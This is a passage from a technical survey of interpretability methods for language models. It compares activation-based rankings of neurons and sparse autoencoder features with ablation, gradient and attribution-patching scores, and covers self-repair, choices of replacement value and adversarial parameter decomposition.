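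Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, made the most direct comparison at the level of single neurons. They gave five recent Qwen and Gemma models a short record with a website's name and address and asked for one of the two. They used ablation to find the heads that the task depended on, between one and nine per model. Within those heads, they ranked every neuron (here, one number in a head's output) in two ways. One ranking used the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when they set the neuron to zero. The other used how well the neuron's activation distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones, without changing the model.

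The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, they had the same top head but different top neurons, and in the last, both differed. Sharing a top head is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because one of those three models had only one head and another had two. Requiring the same top neuron is also a strict test, since several neurons may carry nearly the same signal and be almost tied. Kadir and colleagues still conclude that the rankings are not interchangeable.

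They also found that activations can depend heavily on the data. In Qwen3.5-9B, a detector built on the neuron with the largest removal effect separated the two kinds of prompts perfectly on examples from the original source, but did worse than guessing on internet records from a different source. Detectors that used the whole output of the selected heads still worked well on the new records in all five models.

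## Do the most active sparse autoencoder features matter most?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore study sparse autoencoder features instead, usually starting with the most active ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a model's hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder uses this list to rebuild the hidden state:

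x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j,

where a_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is the direction that training has found for it, and b is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most activations at zero. In the version from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder keeps only the k largest activations for each token. Their largest autoencoder has 16 million features and reconstructs activations from GPT-4.

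Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what those texts have in common. The name therefore describes what activates the feature, not how the feature affects later layers.

Gao and colleagues keep every feature's direction at length 1, so a feature's activation equals the length of its contribution to the hidden state. This removes the arbitrary scale that makes the activations of ReLU neurons hard to compare. If the directions are also perpendicular, dropping feature j adds about a_j² to the squared reconstruction error. They therefore define a feature's importance as its average squared activation. This is a sensible score for reconstructing the hidden state, but it doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output.

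### What zeroing a feature does to the output

Setting feature j to zero changes the hidden state by −a_j d_j. Let F be the output of interest, such as the logit of the correct answer, and let g_j be the rate at which F rises as a_j increases. To first order, zeroing the feature lowers F by

a_j × g_j.

This is activation times gradient, the score that Mozer and Smolensky's gates give for a neuron. In this invented example, a hidden state consists of two perpendicular features.

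| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 2 |
| Share of the hidden state's squared length | 94% | 6% |
| Gradient of the correct answer's logit | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Estimated drop in the logit when zeroed | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Feature 1 makes up nearly all of the hidden state, but later layers hardly use it. Ranking by activation alone assumes all features have the same gradient, much as magnitude pruning assumes equal curvature. The ranking can still be right if activations differ more than gradients do. A gradient can also be negative, which means the feature makes the answer less likely, and activation strength doesn't show this.

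Gao and colleagues used activation times gradient to search for features in GPT-2. They wrote a prompt, chose some next words as positive examples and others as negative, and sorted the features by their estimated effect on the difference in logits between the two groups. They quickly found a profanity feature this way, and forcing its activation to negative values made the model swear much less. They did not report how well a search by activation alone would have worked.

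### Masking the highest and lowest features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Beyond Input Activations*, using Gemma 2 9B Instruct and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on layer 9. The model read a passage of about 120 words and answered a question whose answer was a short phrase from the passage. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

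For each question, they ranked the features by mean activation over the prompt and, separately, by mean activation times the gradient of the model's answer, a method they call GradSAE. They then set the highest- or lowest-ranked features to zero at every token and checked whether the model still gave exactly the right answer. They zeroed at most about 51 features at a time, half the number active at a typical last token.

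| Features set to zero | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | About 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 94.8% | 91.8% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 53.4% |
| Highest activation times gradient | 80.5% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| Lowest activation | 100% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Lowest activation times gradient | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

Zeroing the single feature ranked highest by activation times gradient did more damage than zeroing the twenty most active features. Only 18% of the 51 most active features were also in the top 51 by activation times gradient.

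When Shu and colleagues asked different questions about the same passage, the sets of most active features overlapped by 90%, while the sets chosen by activation times gradient overlapped by 50%. This suggests that the most active features mainly reflect the passage, even though each question requires different information from it.

For the lowest-ranked features, the choice of ranking made no practical difference. The two sets of 51 had almost no members in common (0.3%), yet removing either did almost no harm. Shu and colleagues conclude that the model can do without far more than 51 features. This was an easy test, since a whole passage probably activates many hundreds of features at one token or another, and the lowest 51 may barely be active. Someone who only wants to discard features could use either ranking, but activation is a poor way to find the features responsible for an answer.

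The gap between the two rankings was wider in later layers. Zeroing about 51 features chosen by activation left 73.8% of answers correct at layer 20 and 69.5% at layer 31, compared with 9.1% and 6.5% when the features were chosen by activation times gradient. The gap was narrower in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where zeroing ten features left 80.0% of answers correct with the activation ranking and 58.1% with activation times gradient.

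The study has no control that removes random sets of features, so we can't tell how much of the damage from removing the most active features is specific to them. It also covers only short factual answers that the model got right. The gradient came from the same answer used to measure the damage, so the result is about which features matter for one answer, not for the model in general.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested predictions of how removing single features affects four models' answers on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Among features whose removal changed the answer's log-probability at all, activation times gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which estimates from many prompts how the answer's log-probability varies with a feature's activation, was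 right in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because it used only the last token, where many of the features were never active, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical test ranked features by the association between their activations and the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the hidden state only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked one. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

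### Explaining an activation and affecting the output

Researchers often judge a set of features by the *variance explained*, the share of the variation in the hidden state that the features reproduce. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) calculated it for two sets of features on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with 1,024 features that reconstructed the hidden state at the last word of the prompt. The ten most active features on each prompt explained 84% of the variance. The other set was fifteen features that a researcher would connect with the task, because each was much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Together, they explained 31%.

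Neither percentage measures how much the features affect the answer. Explained variance depends on a direction's size. In the two-feature example above, feature 1 would explain most of the variance in the hidden state and almost none in the output. Only ablation can show which features the model uses, and Munigety ablated the name features but not the ten most active ones, so the study can't show which set affects the answer more.

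Zeroing one name feature lowered the logit difference from about 3.8 by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the right answer. It hardly changed the difference on other prompts. With all fifteen name features set to zero, the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Munigety takes this as a sign of redundant pathways, but it's weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature is strongly active mainly for its own name. Zeroing all fifteen may therefore remove little more from any one prompt than zeroing only the feature for the correct name.

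Among ten of the name features, those whose activity differed most between right and wrong answers tended to have smaller effects when zeroed (a correlation of −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer, and zeroing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active when Jane was the right answer, but zeroing it caused a drop of 1.16. Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results don't support the assumption that the most selective features matter most.

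Rewording the prompts gave clearer evidence that a feature's effect can change much more than its activation. Munigety changed "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave" to the pattern "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was Mary who handed". The name features' activations fell by only 10% to 20%, but the average effect of zeroing one fell by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. Since the activations changed so little, most of the drop must come from how later layers used the features. The autoencoder was small and was trained on only 2,000 prompts of the original pattern, so features from larger autoencoders may be less sensitive to rewording.

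Variance explained can even mislead as a measure of reconstruction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total, a factor of about 890 in this case.

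Measuring the model's loss has a similar problem if the baseline is too easy to beat. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden state with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction, which recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the whole hidden state to zero. But the model then predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The autoencoder captured most of the hidden state but lost information that the model needed.

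### Inserting a few words

Activation can also mislead researchers about what a feature represents. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. But reasoning texts contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds only to such words could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They first took each feature's peak activation on every text and ranked the features by

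d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / standard deviation.

The top 100 features in each combination became the candidates. For each one, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most, inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, and measured the rise in activation on the same scale. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold, but in the main experiments between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8. These features respond at least partly to vocabulary, since inserting a few words doesn't turn the text into an argument.

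Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the remaining candidates using another language model, which generated a hypothesis about what activated each feature. In up to ten rounds, it tried to write texts without reasoning that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that they no longer did. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of textbook solutions.

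The standard was strict, since a feature could follow reasoning in most texts and still fail because of a few exceptions. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features. Their results show that a large difference in activation isn't enough to justify the name "reasoning feature". These features could still be important, since one that detects the word "wait" could have a large effect on what the model writes next.

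### Features that respond to input and features that change output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They began by multiplying each feature's direction by the weights that turn the final hidden state into logits, a technique called the *logit lens*. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly. They then computed two scores:

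- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among those 20.
- The *output score* measures how likely the best-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes when the researchers strongly boost the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

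Few of the features they sampled from two Gemma models scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, those in the last third typically had high output scores, and those in between usually scored low on both. This fits the larger gap that Shu and colleagues found in later layers. But the input score measures which tokens activate a feature, not how strongly, so the study doesn't directly test a ranking by activation strength.

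### Steering as a test of importance

Boosting a feature to change what a model writes is called *steering*. Arad and colleagues found that steering worked better after they discarded features with low output scores. On a benchmark that rates the steered text, they scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another. Earlier researchers had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for autoencoder features, so the new scores were about 2.9 and 3.4 times as high. Only part of that gain came from discarding features. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 when they kept all the features, so discarding some improved their scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at about 1.07.

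Activation-based rankings did poorly in other steering tests too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical activation scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 groups of candidate features. Ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 groups, compared with three for the association test and one for the probe.

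However, steering and ablation measure different things. To first order, increasing a feature's activation by s changes the output by s × g_j, regardless of the feature's normal activation. Removing a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no effect there, but increasing its activation may still steer the model strongly. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers can respond to a feature, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on it.

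Shu and colleagues found that removing ten features destroyed about half of the model's answers, but inserting ten rarely produced a different one. For the insertion test, they took two questions about the same passage, set the top features for the first question to zero, and inserted the top features for the second. If those features carried the answer, the model should have answered the second question. It did so in only 8.0% of cases with ten features chosen by activation times gradient, and in 4.6% with ten chosen by activation. Inserting more features lowered both rates.

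A drop in performance after steering is harder to interpret. When Ma and colleagues boosted three of their candidate reasoning features by twice their maximum activation, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The model might have needed those features at their normal level, but a large push in an arbitrary direction can also disrupt a model. Ma and colleagues did not test random directions for comparison.

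Steering may also fail because a feature has different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active features from Gemma 2 2B on many prompts and compared how all the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features linked to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat more regular effects, though usually along several directions. Features linked to operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, presumably because the word to copy was different each time. Such a feature may be needed on every prompt but useless for steering towards any particular word.

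## When do gradients and single removals give the wrong answer?

Like size, measured removal and activation times gradient can miss important components, and size sometimes finds the ones they miss.

Suppose two components have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is min(1, a + b), their sum capped at 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either activation doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero. Setting one activation to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Gradients and single removals therefore both give each component a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

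Ranking by activation would place both components above any weaker one. But it would rank b just as highly if the output did not depend on b, so its success here is partly luck.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradients are zero because the output is *saturated*, meaning that small changes have no effect on it. This can happen with a single component. If the output is min(1, a) and a is 3, the gradient is zero, but removing the component lowers the output from 1 to 0.

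Integrated gradients handles this case by averaging the gradient along the path from the replacement value to the actual value, then multiplying by the distance between them. As *a* rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the removal effect.

If only one component moves along the path, its score equals the effect of removing it, apart from the error of using a limited number of steps. For the capped pair, moving a alone therefore gives zero again. Researchers can instead move all components together. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, their sum reaches the cap halfway, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the effect of removing both. But this path runs through combinations of activations that a real model may never produce.

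### Attribution patching

Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt is *activation patching*. *Attribution patching* estimates the result without running the test:

estimated change ≈ (replacement value − actual value) × gradient.

With a replacement value of zero, attribution patching is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) credit the idea partly to Molchanov and colleagues' pruning work, and find two common ways attribution patching misses important components.

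Gradients can give the wrong answer when attention is saturated. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. The first token then gets a weight of 0.9997. If patching lowers the difference in scores by 10, the weight falls to 0.12. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.003 instead of 0.88. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two extra forward passes (ordinary runs of the model).

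The other problem is cancellation. A component may raise the answer's logit by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. When the blocked layer carries the opposing effect, the estimate reveals the component's direct contribution. This method takes one backward pass per layer. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the problem, because the effects rarely cancel on all of them.

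Kramár and colleagues call the method with both changes AtP\*. They tested it on models with 410 million to 12 billion weights by counting how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest patching effects. Plain attribution patching beat every other approximation they tried, and the changes improved it further. They focused on missed components because researchers can easily catch overrated ones by patching the top candidates. To bound the effects they might still have missed, they patched random subsets of the remaining components. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, which is false for components like the capped pair.

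### How large are the errors?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the curvature of the whole path from a component to the output. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

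They instead added the second-order Taylor term for the whole path, the same kind of term that Optimal Brain Damage uses for weights. When the replacement was far from the actual value, they split the change into several steps and corrected each one. For the Mary-and-John task and factual recall, the table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

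| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature added, 1 step | Curvature added, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

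With five steps, the correction was about as accurate as integrated gradients. On Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error because the replacement was too far away for a quadratic approximation. No method did well on the facts task, in which Zhang and Wang replaced one word of the prompt with a random one. This may have changed the activations more than swapping a name does.

The rankings were more accurate than these errors suggest. Across all heads, Kendall's coefficient between attribution patching and measured effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads, and the correction found all of them. But individual heads can be badly misranked. One head that detects repeated words was 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the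 correction moved it only to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also flag scores as unreliable when the curvature term is large relative to the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging 40% of the components caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were acceptable. They suggest correcting only the flagged components. But by their count, the correction takes at least two backward passes per head, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so patching seems better for a short list of heads.

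In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared methods by the whole circuits they select, using four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the components did best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods in this benchmark are attribution patching and a version of it that uses integrated gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark and reports that the rankings from different methods differ mainly on MLP layers.

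### Redundancy and self-repair

Zhang and Wang measured errors against the effect of patching one component at a time, so a method with no error would still give both components of the capped pair a score of zero.

Real models have this kind of redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the top answer's logit when later layers are frozen. The *total effect* is how far the logit falls when later layers can change in response.

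When a layer in the middle of the model was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would appear to contribute only about 0.3. Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down and now pushed less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't be the cause of the compensation.

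Gradients don't avoid the problem. The response was roughly proportional to the loss, so the slope of the output already includes most of it.

Some self-repair happens without another component taking over. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its hidden state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and removal makes the remainder 2% larger. The logit falls to 9.7 × 1.02 ≈ 9.89, a drop of 0.11 instead of 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's original effect, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying measured effects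 by a fixed factor.

Layers also oppose each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the hidden state on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated). When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

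This is also a problem for size. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern. Much interpretability research uses GPT-2, so its results may understate how often the pattern appears in newer models.

Measuring the direct effect, which is what a component itself adds to the answer, avoids self-repair but misses components that only supply information to later ones. For example, a head that acts on an earlier word of the prompt has no direct effect on the next word. The total effect measures how much the output depends on a component once the rest of the model has responded. A large gap between the direct and total effects is a reason to test components together.

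### Zero, the mean or another prompt

The value that replaces an activation affects what a removal test measures. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on prompts where the next word is "he" and 8 on equally common prompts where it is "she". Each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "he". On a "he" prompt, the possible replacements give these results.

| Replacement | New activation | Drop in the logit of "he" |
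|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Mean over all prompts | 9 | 1 |
| Value from a "she" prompt | 8 | 2 |
| Value from another "he" prompt | 10 | 0 |

Replacing a neuron's output with zero tests whether the model depends on that output at all, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Replacing it with the mean tests whether the model depends on how the output for this prompt differs from the average. Using the value from a "she" prompt tests whether the model uses the difference between "he" and "she", and using the value from another "he" prompt tests whether it uses any other difference between the two prompts. A neuron can matter greatly in one of these tests and not at all in another, as happens with massive activations.

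Drawing the replacement from random prompts, called *resampling*, gives an average drop of 1 here, the same as replacing with the mean. The two methods can give different results when later layers respond nonlinearly, because the mean may be a value that never occurs, like the 9 in this example.

The choice of replacement also affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. Replacing the head's output with zero shortened the hidden state on 100% of these tokens, compared with 98.75% for the mean and 90.66% for resampling. For another head in that layer, replacement with zero sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been helping, because rescaling the shorter hidden state added more to the logit than removing the head took away.

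### Removing and restoring

Researchers can detect redundant components by starting from a run in which every component has its replacement value, then restoring one component at a time. If a and b both start at zero, restoring either one raises min(1, a + b) from 0 to 1.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the capped pair as an OR gate, where either input alone is enough to produce the output. In an AND gate, the output needs both inputs, and in what they call an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute separately. The following table uses a simple function for each gate, with a = b = 1.

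| | OR: min(1, a + b) | AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | ADDER: (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of restoring one input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs moved together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing both inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring finds the inputs of OR gates but misses those of AND gates, while removing does the opposite. Integrated gradients finds both kinds but doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests, assigning a connection to an AND gate if it matters only when removed and to an OR gate if it matters only when restored. In language models, the OR gates typically joined several backup routes for the same function. The two tests must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

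Removing connections one after another, as ACDC does, finds only part of an OR gate. Once the first input is gone, the second becomes essential and stays. The resulting circuit can do the task, but it omits the first input, which is a backup. Disabling only that circuit may therefore leave the model still working.

### The cost of testing combinations

The table shows how many passes each test takes on one prompt, for n components and for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

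| Test | n components | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate for all components | about 1 forward, 1 backward | about 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Remove each component alone | n forward | 144 forward |
| Remove every pair | n(n − 1)/2 forward | 10,296 forward |
| Remove every combination | 2ⁿ forward | about 2 × 10⁴³ forward |

Attribution patching needs a second forward pass to get the replacement values. Single removals are practical for heads but not for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own forward pass. More accurate estimates can also take a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients for single heads at about 25 days per task on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for their one-step correction on their larger models.

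No one can test every combination of even 144 heads. Researchers can only sample combinations or search for the harmful ones.

### Building joint removal into the method

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for harmful combinations while they are still choosing the components. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Training looks for subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one token.

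A second network learns to predict the *causal importance* of every subcomponent at every token, a number g between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay, while removing any combination of subcomponents with g = 0, fully or partly, should not change the model's output. To enforce this, the procedure multiplies each subcomponent by some number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the importance values low.

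For the capped pair, this requirement means that the two importance values must add up to at least 1. If both were 0, the procedure could remove both components, and the output would fall to 0. The method therefore can't give both components an importance of 0, as gradients and single removals do. But values of 1 and 0 are as acceptable as 0.5 and 0.5, so it may still give one of the two backups an importance of 0.

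Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be a weaker test than allowing every combination of removals, because it can miss effects that cancel. If the output is 1 + a − b, with a and b both 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

Random combinations of strengths would often miss the harmful ones. If the output fails only when ten particular subcomponents are all below half strength, random strengths cause the failure about once in 1,024 tries. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also choose some combinations *adversarially*, using gradients to adjust the strengths in the direction that changes the output most.

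A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly the current input matches the direction it reads, multiplied by the length of the direction it writes. A highly active subcomponent can still have a causal importance close to zero if later parts of the model suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues use activation to describe what happens locally and causal importance to describe what the output depends on.

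They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token. When they scaled every subcomponent by its importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training, so the scaled subcomponents leave out much of what it learned.

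A pair of subcomponents in the second layer, one for queries and one for keys, made several heads attend to recent tokens. Of the query subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues removed, only the one in this pair greatly reduced that attention. This would have been hard to find by removing heads one at a time, because each removal would leave part of the behaviour in place.

The importance values are only partly reliable. Bushnaq and colleagues tested them by searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents and measuring how far the output moved from the original. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical outputs.

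| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents are essential to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but not complete robustness, because a long enough search can add up tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough. The model is small by current standards, and a trained network predicts the importance values, so those values can be wrong on any given token. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace how subcomponents influence each other, and gradients can underestimate a connection that passes through saturated attention.
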